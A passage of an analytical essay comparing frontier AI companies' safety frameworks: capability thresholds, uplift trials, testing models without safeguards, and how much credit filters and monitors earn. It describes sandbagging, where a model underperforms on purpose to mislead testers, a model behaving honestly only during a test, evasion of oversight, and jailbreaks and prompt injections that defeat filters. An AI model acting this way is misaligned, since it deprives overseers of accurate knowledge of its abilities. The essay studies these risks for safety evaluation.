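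If a model stays below these scores, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached the High threshold. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive," such as probing by human experts, tests by an outside organization or a study in a working laboratory. The group then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so a high score doesn't automatically put a model over the threshold.

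Meta describes its tests as sensitive detectors, meant to confirm that a risk is absent. For cyberattack, it provisionally rates a model High if the model's success rate reaches 75 percent in any category of simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. It then holds back deployment until harder tests are complete. Meta gives no such number for chemical and biological weapons, but says it will compare results where possible with a level of performance that would remove an existing bottleneck, such as that of a domain expert.

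Proxy tests are better at showing that a model is below a capability threshold than at showing that it has crossed one. A model that cannot answer basic questions about growing cells is unlikely to guide a beginner through a whole project, but one that answers every question might still fail to help, because the beginner may not know what to ask, may misread the answer or may contaminate the sample. As models pass more of these tests, companies lose their easiest way of showing that a threshold is still some distance off.

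A low score is reassuring only if the testing drew out the model's full ability. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to prompt it or connect it to tools. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its own tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, but it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

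### A trial with 153 novices

A human uplift trial comes closer to the wording of a threshold, because it measures what people achieve with a model's help. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI and compare how many in each group succeed. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial with 153 people in a real laboratory. Of these, 77 were allowed to use large language models and 76 used the internet without them.

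Most participants were undergraduates, and 84 percent scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of biology experience. Half came from the biological sciences, about a third from other science and technical fields, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. The trial ran for 39 sessions, and the 128 people who attended at least 35 counted as having followed the protocol. The researchers kept the other 25 in the main analysis and treated them as not having completed the work.

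Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in completing a core set of biology tasks. This is evidence against assuming that a model that writes impressive answers can make a beginner competent in the laboratory. The participants were a fair match, at least in education, for the novices that OpenAI and Anthropic describe.

This result does not show that the models were below either company's threshold. "No significant difference" means that the researchers could not distinguish any effect from chance, and a trial of this size can miss large effects. If 10 percent of people would finish without AI and 20 percent with it, a standard statistical test with about 77 people in each group would miss that doubling more than half the time. The companies have not said whether a doubling would count as "meaningful" or "significant" help.

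The trial's baseline also differs from OpenAI's. The comparison group had the internet of 2025, which presumably offered more help than the tools of 2021, so the trial may understate uplift as OpenAI defines it. The group was meant to work without AI, but four of its 76 members said they had occasionally used AI tools for study. Hong and colleagues found that excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

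The participants differed from attackers in motivation as well as intent. About one in six stopped early or missed too many sessions, which a determined group might not do. Laboratory tasks also leave out parts of a weapons project, such as obtaining restricted materials and releasing the agent. The result applies to models from mid-2025, several generations behind those on sale by the end of 2026. It provides almost no evidence about Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, which concerns actors with PhD-level support and millions of dollars.

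A larger trial with current models could settle some of this, but it would take months, and companies now release new models faster than that. Uplift trials are therefore more useful for checking whether quicker proxy tests predict uplift than for deciding whether to release each model.

### Safety margins

A company tests its models at intervals, and a model can improve between tests. If the company acts only when a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold, it may be too late to build the safeguards. Most frameworks therefore include some kind of margin.

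Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical Capability Levels. Suppose a model reaches the critical level when it scores 80 on the company's tests, models gain 2 points a month, and the company runs a full assessment every four months. An alert threshold of 70 is low enough, because a model just under it today would score about 78 at the next assessment. If progress speeds up to 4 points a month, the same model would score about 86 at the next assessment, having passed the critical level without triggering an alert. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress makes its margin too small.

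When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If the model is well short of the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the company can move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when the threshold was too sensitive, but it leaves the company to judge whether its own thresholds are too sensitive.

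Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm, and they have requirements of their own. The company must assess the residual risk at both tracked and critical levels, but it adds a safety case only at the critical ones. The tracked and critical levels for weapons describe the same actors and differ mainly in how much harm could result, so a model will probably reach the tracked level first, which would make that level an early warning too.

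In its original policy, Anthropic tried to set its margin in advance by requiring a sixfold buffer, measured in effective computing power, between a model that passed its tests and the dangerous level of ability. If the company retests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a model with a sixfold buffer should still be below the threshold at the next test.

It is hard to know whether the buffer is really sixfold. Testers would have to predict what a model trained with six times the effective computing power could do, and Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not predict this confidently. In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer and had relied on observation and rough forecasts. Anthropic considered the danger minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but it said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

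In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with a requirement to estimate informally how further training and research would change a model's performance. It also replaced its predefined tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic still described a precise buffer as a goal. Dropping the fixed buffer was probably right, since nobody knew how to meet it, but outsiders lost a standard they could have held the company to.

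A company can also build in the margin by acting as soon as it can't show that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives an example. On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which was still in development. Before giving Astra that rating, it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI formally gave the rating on September 1, so acting on the doubt gained more than three weeks.

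Help Net Security reports that OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. Hong and colleagues' trial tested models from that year, but its null result doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong. A company that acts because it cannot rule out a danger will sometimes act when there is none. As proxy tests become too easy, though, the company may be unable to rule out danger for almost any leading model, and the rule will then do little to identify which ones need the most protection.

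### Should thresholds be precise or flexible?

Precise thresholds make it easier to tell when a company has broken a commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. If that level is defined by whether a model gives "significant" help, staff can avoid the pause without breaking the commitment by arguing that the help is not yet significant.

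The newsletter ailabwatch made this kind of criticism in 2025, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It called version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified," and expressed moderate worry about the thresholds. It also objected that the framework was not much of a commitment because OpenAI mostly did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

Anthropic has made the most detailed case for flexibility. It argues that predefined tests can miss new risks or trigger warnings far too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. The company now says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026 because the wording was hard to apply, which partly supports this claim.

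Precise wording may also have been less binding than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published with Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, anticipated that some people would be upset about the move away from "hard commitments." But it pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the company had said it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

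That is true, but a revision is at least visible. If Anthropic changed "hundreds" of specialists to "dozens," the edit would appear in its changelog, whereas if its staff came to read "significantly help" more narrowly, the text would stay the same and outsiders might never find out. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, noting that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties judge whether developers' arguments are adequate, but such review is still optional for most of its reports.

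A company can combine the two approaches by using precise thresholds where mistakes do little harm. For example, a model wrongly flagged by Meta's 75 percent score for hacking challenges only has to take more tests. An equally rigid score for the final decision would be more dangerous, since a model could fall just below it and still be able to help an attacker. That decision needs judgment, but the company could still state the baseline and say roughly how large an increase in success it would count as significant. For known biological weapons, OpenAI has stated the baseline but not the size of the increase, and Anthropic has stated neither.

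## When is a model tested as if it had no safeguards?

A model that refuses every question about growing a pathogen will score zero on a test of whether it can help someone grow one, no matter how much it could help without its safeguards. To test a model without giving credit for its safeguards, companies therefore try to use a version that doesn't refuse. They decide which safeguards the model needs only after they have classified it.

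Besides avoiding circular reasoning, testing a model without safeguards allows for their sudden failure. A user may find a jailbreak, or an engineer may switch off a filter by mistake, but a model's capabilities don't normally disappear that way. Theft is another reason for the test. Someone who steals a model's weights can run a copy without the company's filters and monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing, so the score without safeguards is the better guide to how well the company should protect the weights.

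A rating that counts safeguards also doesn't show how much a model's safety depends on them. A model with no knowledge of pathogens and a model with expert knowledge and good refusals can get the same score, though only the second becomes dangerous if the refusals stop working.

Nuclear safety has an older version of this practice. In an "unmitigated" hazard analysis, analysts at US Department of Energy facilities estimate what an accident would do without controls such as ventilation filters. They use the result to decide which controls the facility needs and how reliable those controls must be. They may still take into account some basic facts about the facility, such as how much radioactive material it holds. AI companies similarly have to decide what counts as part of the model and what counts as a safeguard.

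### One model, two tests

Suppose a company tests its models with 100 questions about the practical problems of making a known biological agent, and has set its capability threshold at 60 correct answers. Without refusals or filters, its new model gets 72 right. The version meant for the public answers only 3 questions and gets 2 right.

Under a no-credit test, the model has crossed the threshold, so the company has to protect the weights, watch for misuse and try to break its own safeguards before release. Suppose a second company has an identical model, but its rule allows it to release any model that answers fewer than 5 of the 100 questions. The model passes, and the company has no further duties under that rule.

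Six months later, someone publishes a jailbreak that makes the model answer 90 of the questions. Later, a thief steals the weights and removes the refusals completely.

| Situation | Questions answered | Correct answers | Test with safeguards (limit: fewer than 5 answered) | No-credit test (threshold: 60 correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 3 | 2 | Pass | Threshold crossed |
| After the jailbreak | 90 | 65 | Fail | Threshold crossed |
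| After the theft | 100 | 72 | Fail | Threshold crossed |

The jailbreak is equally bad for both companies, but the first should already have monitoring that could detect it, and its rating is still correct. The second may not discover that its rating is wrong until it repeats the test. It could have added the same protections voluntarily, but it had no reason to under its rule.

### How the companies separate ability from safeguards

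OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), required two ratings of each model's risk, one before mitigation and one after. OpenAI planned to record both on a scorecard, using a scale of low, medium, high and critical. It would run the same tests on the model with and without mitigations. For the pre-mitigation rating, the versions tested would include some fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse.

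If a model was rated high before mitigation, OpenAI had to strengthen its security, because a thief could get around the other safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after mitigation was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or below. OpenAI gave a hypothetical example of a model that could complete some freelance jobs with assistance before mitigation but none afterward, so its autonomy rating fell from medium to low.

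The weakness was in the second rating, which covered the model with its safeguards. As the ailabwatch newsletter pointed out, safeguards usually work when a tester simply asks a dangerous question, but a user can still get around them with a jailbreak. A low score therefore showed mainly that the safeguards worked against people who weren't trying to defeat them. The newsletter also said that OpenAI had ignored its own plan to test fine-tuned versions.

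OpenAI dropped the second rating in April 2025 and called rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed." Under version 2 of its framework, it classifies each model once. It tests a version with a "negligible" rate of safety refusals, using the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools or helps it work through long tasks). It then examines each safeguard separately in a second report. OpenAI also removed the low and medium levels because it had not been using them in practice.

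Google DeepMind also has two stages, which it calls inherent and residual risk assessment. If a model reaches none of the capability levels in the first stage, the company considers its risk acceptable and does not need the second, so a mistake in the first stage could leave a dangerous model without further assessment. Google DeepMind's description of the tests mentions scaffolding, extra computing power and "other augmentations," but not a version of the model without refusals. But the company is asking what the model could contribute "without appropriate mitigations," and a test that left refusals in place would not show that.

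Under version 2 of its policy, Anthropic assumed that attackers might jailbreak a model or steal its weights, so it tested model versions without harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic could deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold but had the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. If it couldn't put those safeguards in place immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

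The Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced with version 3 combine the two stages, since they end in a judgment about the remaining risk. A reader can see how much of that judgment depends on safeguards only if Anthropic also reports the test results without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies on safety, credited Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in tests of autonomous research and of scheming against human control, meaning that its testers drew out much of what the models could do.

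### xAI's limit on answers

xAI, which makes the Grok models, used a rule much like that of the second company in the example. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on December 30 of that year, a system was acceptable for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions from an internal set on biology and chemistry. The company also measured ability with public benchmarks on virology, hazardous knowledge and hacking, but the framework set no limits for those scores.

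The difference mattered because Grok 4 significantly outperformed human experts on biology tests, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). Those results don't prove that it could guide a novice through a weapons project, but they left xAI relying heavily on refusals and filters. For cyberattacks, xAI did base its choice of safeguards on the models' abilities. Outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional, so xAI relied only on its basic refusal policy.

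A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, criticized an earlier version of the framework (August 2025) that had the same limit. The post objected that xAI did not say whether the limit applied to questions asked with a jailbreak. Even if it did, a low answer rate on a fixed set of questions would not show that the safeguards were robust, because a user who found one jailbreak that always worked could keep using it. The post also reported that Grok 4 still complied with a direct request for procedures to make sarin after xAI had claimed answer rates of 0 or 1 percent on harmful queries. That is one example, but it suggests that xAI's questions were unlike some of the obvious ones a user might ask.

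Later results from xAI show that the wording of a request can greatly affect how often a filter misses it. In the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI reported that its input filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology requests, and 20 percent when testers added a prompt injection, which is text meant to override a system's instructions. For chemistry, the figure rose from 0 to 12 percent. The model may still refuse a request that the filter misses, so these figures are not the rates at which the model answers. But if xAI had applied its 1 in 20 limit to the filter alone, the filter would have passed the biology test without the injection and failed the one with it by a wide margin.

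The latest known version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on June 30 and no longer includes the numerical limit. xAI now assesses residual risk by reviewing "risk tiers" for each category. The numerical limit was a poor measure, but outsiders don't have a better one now because the framework doesn't define the tiers.

xAI's testing has moved closer to a no-credit test. For xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, the company ran most of its hacking and biology tests without the safeguards it uses in production. It reported refusals separately, and gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version for cyber testing. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent on a test of practical virology, up from 65.5 percent for Grok 4.5. xAI says that the new model is below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, which is knowledge useful for both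 legitimate and harmful purposes. But the public framework doesn't contain those thresholds, so nobody outside the company can check this.

It is also unclear whether xAI removed the refusals it had trained into the model or only the filters and instructions around it. Tests in the model card's biology section ran without production safeguards "unless otherwise stated," but in one of them Grok 4.6 refused 90.7 percent of the most sensitive requests. Either xAI left the safeguards on for that test without saying so, or the model still refused after xAI had removed them. In the second case, refusals might have lowered some of the other scores.

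### What counts as a safeguard?

Filtered training data is harder to classify as a safeguard than refusals and filters are. If a company removes papers on dangerous viruses before training, the resulting model may lack the knowledge to work with them. OpenAI lists data filtering as a safeguard, along with "unlearning," which means erasing knowledge after training. But its capability tests only require a version that seldom refuses, and turning off refusals doesn't restore the missing knowledge. The filtering would therefore lower the model's score and could keep the model below the High threshold, even though OpenAI calls data filtering a safeguard.

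To exclude the effect of filtering entirely, OpenAI would have to train a second model on the unfiltered data, which would be very expensive and would create the dangerous model it had tried to avoid. It is more practical to ask whether the attacker in the threat model could undo the filtering. Someone using the model through a website can't retrain it but might be able to paste the missing papers into a conversation, so testers should try that. Someone with the weights could train the model on those papers. If the model still can't help after testers have done what the attacker could do, it is reasonable to treat its missing knowledge as a lack of ability.

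The same approach applies to tools. A chatbot that can't run code may look harmless in a hacking test, but an attacker could run the code it writes on another computer and tell it what happened. OpenAI's tests therefore use good scaffolds, and its Critical threshold for cyberattack refers to a "tool-augmented" model. Google DeepMind tries to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model. Neither approach requires testers to give the model equipment that no plausible attacker has, such as a fully automated laboratory that only one company has. The company can still give credit for limits on internet access or other tools later, when it assesses a particular release.

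A no-credit test of an open-weight model comes close to testing the actual product, because anyone can download the model, run it without the developer's filters, and retrain it to comply with any request. OpenAI therefore gives fine-tuning as an example of what its tests should include if it plans to release the weights. Refusal training gets very little credit in this case, so the residual risk from misuse is almost as high as the inherent risk. Google DeepMind can waive its recommended level of protection for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks, but it would still have to find the risk acceptable, mostly without relying on safeguards that users could remove.

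### When the model's disposition is the safeguard

For risks from misalignment, the most important safeguard may be that a capable model has no tendency to do harm. Testers can't turn this off the way they can turn off a filter. OpenAI still treats it as a safeguard, and accepts evidence that a model "consistently applies human values" as one way to argue that the model is safe.

A no-credit test for misalignment would have to assume that the model is hostile and measure what it could get away with. One of OpenAI's suggestions for testing its oversight comes close to this. Testers can train an agent to be as hostile as they like, or act as a hostile agent themselves, and see whether the company's monitors catch the harmful behavior. The result doesn't depend on whether the real model is well behaved.

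Google DeepMind's lower threshold for misalignment also depends on ability. A model reaches it if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Google DeepMind considers the model's disposition only afterward, when it can accept the risk if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. This order makes sense because tests of disposition are easier to fool than tests of ability, and a mistake about disposition matters far more in a model that could evade oversight.

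Anthropic has supplemented its capability assessments with sabotage risk reports. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it has published a version of the report for Claude Opus 4.6.

xAI's 2025 framework relied on a measure of disposition alone. To limit the risk of losing control of a model, xAI required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo and has to say whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that this had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and that a model hiding its real aims could simply behave honestly during the test.

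xAI did not keep to even this limit. A week after publishing the August 2025 framework, according to the same post, it announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the risk was low because the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas and people would mainly use it for programming. That may have been true, but it was an argument about ability and use, and the rule made no exception for either.

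### Models that underperform on purpose

Even a version of a model that never refuses may not show its full ability. OpenAI's list of safeguards includes training a model to give "low-risk responses" to dangerous requests. A model trained this way might answer every question but leave out a critical step. Testers who checked only the refusal rate would wrongly conclude that they had removed the safeguard.

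A model might also do badly on purpose to mislead its testers, which researchers call sandbagging. This is worse for a no-credit test than a refusal, which testers can see, because a deliberate mistake looks like ignorance. If the invented model that can answer 72 questions correctly got only 45 right, it would fall below the threshold of 60, and the company would not have to add the safeguards required at that threshold.

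Sandbagging is one of OpenAI's Research Categories, and OpenAI's listed response is to find a way of testing that overcomes it or to use a "conservative upper bound" on what the model could have scored. If testers thought the invented model might be hiding up to 20 points of ability, they would treat its score of 45 as a possible 65 and assume it had crossed the threshold. The 20 points would be hard to choose, because a model that hides its ability well gives testers little evidence of how much it is hiding.

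The newsletter Ailabwatch argued that OpenAI should add a margin of this kind to all its results, whether or not it suspects sandbagging. OpenAI treats its results as a lower limit, but it needs an upper limit to rule out a dangerous ability. Ailabwatch suggested adding a cautious estimate of how much better the model would do with better testing.

### Does the test overstate the risk?

A no-credit test measures a version of the model that most companies never intend to sell. In the example, the public model answers 3 of the 100 dangerous questions, so a rating based on 72 correct answers could make it sound much more dangerous than it is for ordinary users. Because of the rating, the company may also have to spend more on security and monitoring, delay the release, or install filters that block legitimate biologists.

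The main reply is that safeguards count later, when the company decides whether to release the model, so the classification is not an estimate of the final risk. OpenAI can still release a model that reaches its High level if the safeguards are good enough, and in that decision it can count the 97 questions that the public model did not answer. At this stage, Google DeepMind also considers the size of the release and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. The objection would be much stronger if a company classified models without safeguards and then never credited the safeguards.

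This reply works less well at OpenAI's Critical level. Under Version 2, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A high score on a test run without safeguards can therefore stop work on a model even if existing safeguards would have been sufficient. OpenAI could reduce this problem by specifying the safeguards in advance, so it would only have to check that they were in place.

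The test also poses a risk inside the company, because someone has to make and store a version of the model that will help with almost anything. Good isolation reduces this risk, but the risk matters more as models improve. A company that tests dangerous abilities without the model's safeguards therefore needs especially strong monitoring and containment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities as reasons to strengthen both at every stage of training.

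## What must a safeguard show before it counts?

Once a company has classified a model without counting its safeguards, it can claim credit for them, but the right amount of credit is rarely obvious. A filter that blocks half of all dangerous requests probably cuts the risk by less than half, because the people who get past it are likely to be the most determined. A second filter may add almost no protection if it fails on the same requests as the first.

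### What the companies require

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under version 2 of its framework, it first lists the plausible ways a proposed release could lead to that harm. It then picks safeguards against each one, decides how to measure whether they work, and sets an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. The findings go into a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the residual risk and any notable weaknesses in the evidence.

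OpenAI can defend its safeguards against misuse by arguing that users won't be able to get dangerous help from the model (robustness), that the company will catch them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm (usage monitoring), or that the people with access won't misuse it (trust-based access). Together, the claims it makes must cover every plausible route to severe harm that it knows of.

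OpenAI suggests that the evidence could include how much effort red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) needed to defeat a safeguard. It also suggests measuring how quickly the company fixes a known jailbreak and how many accounts a tester can open without being noticed. OpenAI describes all of these as examples and doesn't promise to use any particular one.

OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards with little new stress-testing. This approach is reasonable for a filter that runs outside the model, although a new model may phrase dangerous answers in ways the filter hasn't encountered. It is harder to justify for refusals, because each model learns them during its own training.

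The Safety Advisory Group reviews the report. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Anthropic started with lists of controls and has moved away from them in stages. In October 2024, it replaced many of the specific measures in its ASL-3 standards with the outcomes they had to achieve. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels." In version 3.4, it sets out what a developer should be able to argue. If a model could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should make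 a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or stealing the weights.

That is Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry. For itself, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as robust as its existing ASL-3 measures, including its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are AI filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It expects these protections to meet the industry standard too, but doesn't guarantee it.

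For new weapons, the recommended standard is higher. Even well-funded teams with expert staff should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, and the weights would probably need security close to RAND's SL4, a level designed to resist most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic promises to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses of its models. It says it expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons, but doesn't say this for new ones.

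In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must discuss how effective its safeguards are and analyze the "absolute" risk that remains for each threat model, not just how that risk compares with the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the analysis is adequate. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body decides whether to accept the residual risk.

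| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A "strong argument," as a recommendation to the industry; for known weapons, its own promise is protections no weaker than its existing ones | Residual risk is acceptable |
| Main evidence | Safeguards Report | Risk Report | Residual risk assessment, plus a safety case at critical levels |
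| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance body |
| Stated limit on residual risk | No number | No number | No number |

### From red-team effort to expected harm

A red-team result is hard to use on its own. If it took experts 200 hours to get around a model's safeguards, the company still has to work out what that means for the chance of an attack. Clymer and colleagues (2025) describe one way to do this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their hypothetical developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then puts that estimate into an "uplift model," which calculates how far the extra effort would discourage misuse. After release, the developer keeps updating the estimate as new evidence comes in.

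The quantity to estimate is expected harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm from a success

Suppose ten groups a year try to carry out a biological attack that would kill 10,000 people. Without the model, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the expected toll is 10 deaths a year. With full help from an unprotected model, each group's chance rises to 5 in 10,000 and the expected toll to 50. The model's inherent risk is therefore 40 additional deaths a year.

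Now the developer adds safeguards, and its red team needs 200 hours to get the same help. The developer estimates from what it knows about past attackers that two of the ten groups would spend that long. The other eight would give up on the model and go back to their original chances. Each group that persists adds 4 expected deaths a year, so the residual risk is 8 deaths a year and the credit for the safeguards is 32.

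The 200 hours came from a test, but the estimate that two groups would persist is largely a guess. If four groups would persist, the residual risk doubles to 16, even though the red-team result is the same. We have little data on how much effort would-be biological attackers are willing to make, and the few known cases may not resemble future ones. A developer that uses this method should show how its answer changes under less favorable guesses.

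The speed of repairs also matters. If someone publishes a jailbreak that cuts the work to five hours, nine of the groups might use it, and the residual risk would rise to a rate of 36 deaths a year. If the developer fixes the problem within a week, the average for the year is only about 8.5. If the fix takes three months, the average is 15. These figures assume that attempts are spread evenly over the year and that groups lose the model's help once the jailbreak stops working. In practice, a group could save the answers it already had, so a quick repair deserves somewhat less credit than these figures suggest.

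None of the three companies commits to a calculation like this. OpenAI comes closest, since its suggested red-team measure, "success per resources," is roughly what the first step needs. Even a rough calculation would force a company to say which attackers it thinks a safeguard would and would not stop.

### When two layers count as one

Companies usually combine several safeguards, on the theory that one will catch what another misses. If two filters each miss 10 percent of dangerous requests, and their failures are independent, only 1 percent get past both:

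0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

But two filters trained on similar examples may have some of the same blind spots. Suppose a tenth of each filter's failures have a cause that defeats both filters at once. Those shared failures make up 1 percent of all dangerous requests, and every one of them gets through. Each filter also misses another 9 percent for reasons of its own, and these failures coincide about 0.8 percent of the time:

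0.01 + (0.09 × 0.09) ≈ 0.018

About 1.8 percent of dangerous requests now get through, nearly twice as many as before. The difference grows when the company adds a third filter with the same 10 percent miss rate and the same shared weakness.

| Share of each filter's failures with a common cause | Missed by two filters | Missed by three filters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| One tenth | 1.8% | 1.1% |
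| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

The third filter cuts misses by a factor of ten if the filters fail independently, but it makes almost no difference if half of the failures have a common cause. Even these figures hold only if dangerous requests arrive at random. An attacker who discovers the common weakness will keep using it, and then every request may get through.

In layer of protection analysis, a method used in the chemical industry, engineers give a safeguard credit as an "independent protection layer" only if it can prevent the accident by itself and would still work if the other layers failed. It must also not depend on whatever started the accident, and someone must be able to check that it works. An alarm and an automatic shutoff valve that read the same pressure sensor don't count as two layers, because one broken sensor would disable both.

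Anthropic's safeguards would be harder to count. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for four layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring of the model's answers, and a process for detecting and fixing jailbreaks. These do different jobs, so they are probably more independent than four similar filters would be. But Anthropic planned to update the real-time filters using what the monitoring found. That should improve the filters, though an attack that the monitoring misses would also be missing from their new training data.

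Within the monitoring layer, Anthropic considered having a small, cheap model scan everything and pass only suspicious content to a stronger model. This saves money, but the stronger model mainly removes false alarms and can't catch what the first one missed. If each model catches 90 percent of the dangerous conversations it sees, together they catch 81 percent, because both have to flag a conversation. An analyst who treated the two models as independent layers would calculate a miss rate of 1 percent instead of the real 19 percent.

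Anthropic has since introduced another kind of monitoring, in which Claude checks each conversation for possible harm immediately after answering. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that it has been running since June 2026. On Claude Fable 5, it identified 78 percent of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

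Those percentages are measured against the expensive classifier, so they leave out harmful conversations that neither system detected. Claude also judges its own answers, so if a user has misled it about the purpose of a request, its assessment may repeat the mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that people who try to get around its safeguards may escape detection.

False alarms also limit how much this layer can do. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are high-priority cases, and the 1 percent rate applies to harmless conversations. The system would flag 94 of those 100 and about 10,000 harmless ones. It flags conversations but doesn't block them, so a person or another AI system has to sort through the flagged ones before the company can act. The layer therefore deserves credit only for the cases the company investigates in time.

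### What red-teaming has found

The most direct evidence about misuse safeguards comes from attempts to defeat them. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, outside researchers look for universal jailbreaks in systems with ASL-3 protections. The program also tests whether the company's monitoring can detect such attacks.

Anthropic has also worked with the US and British government institutes that test AI models. It gave their red-teamers direct access to its filters' scores so that they could refine their attacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* concludes that long collaborations can uncover more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation. Ordinary attackers wouldn't have access to the scores, so they might not soon find the same weaknesses. But if testers fail even with the scores, that is better evidence that the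 safeguard works than if they had failed without them.

In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with human bounty hunters, who had targeted the company's biological weapons classifiers from April 20 to September 11. The comparison used the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, which made 24 combinations. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months.

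A company that can run a strong attack in two days can test a new filter before releasing it, fix the weaknesses it finds and test again. Anthropic aimed to outperform its bug bounties with automated attacks by January 2027 and met that goal early. It judged the automated findings "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties, and says it plans to publish more detail.

The comparison measured which attacker did better, and Anthropic did not report how much dangerous help the best attacks obtained, so the results don't show whether any generation of classifiers was strong enough. They suggest that human bounty results had overstated how hard the classifiers were to defeat. A developer that had used months of human effort to estimate how difficult an attack would be would need to redo the estimate, at least for attackers who could build or obtain a similar system. In the invented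 example above, several of the eight groups deterred by 200 hours of work might return if an attack took only two days of computing.

Eight questions are also a small sample, and all of them concerned biological weapons. An automated attacker may be less successful against safeguards that respond to patterns of behavior over weeks, such as account bans or human investigations. Those safeguards need other tests before they earn credit, such as measuring how long a red-teamer can keep misusing an account before the company closes it.

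### Users who get fewer safeguards

Some people have good reasons to do what safeguards are meant to stop. A security tester may need to break into a client's network, and a researcher may need to study how a pathogen spreads. Companies therefore relax the safeguards for users they have vetted. The remaining risk from these users depends less on filters than on whether the company chose the right people.

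Anthropic wrote this exception into its policy in October 2024. Systems open to the general public still had to pass intensive red-teaming. For internal use, safety testing and "sufficiently trusted users," Anthropic instead required a combination of access controls and monitoring. It planned to vet applicants for their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work, and called this vetting a "compensating control," a safeguard that makes up for a weaker one elsewhere.

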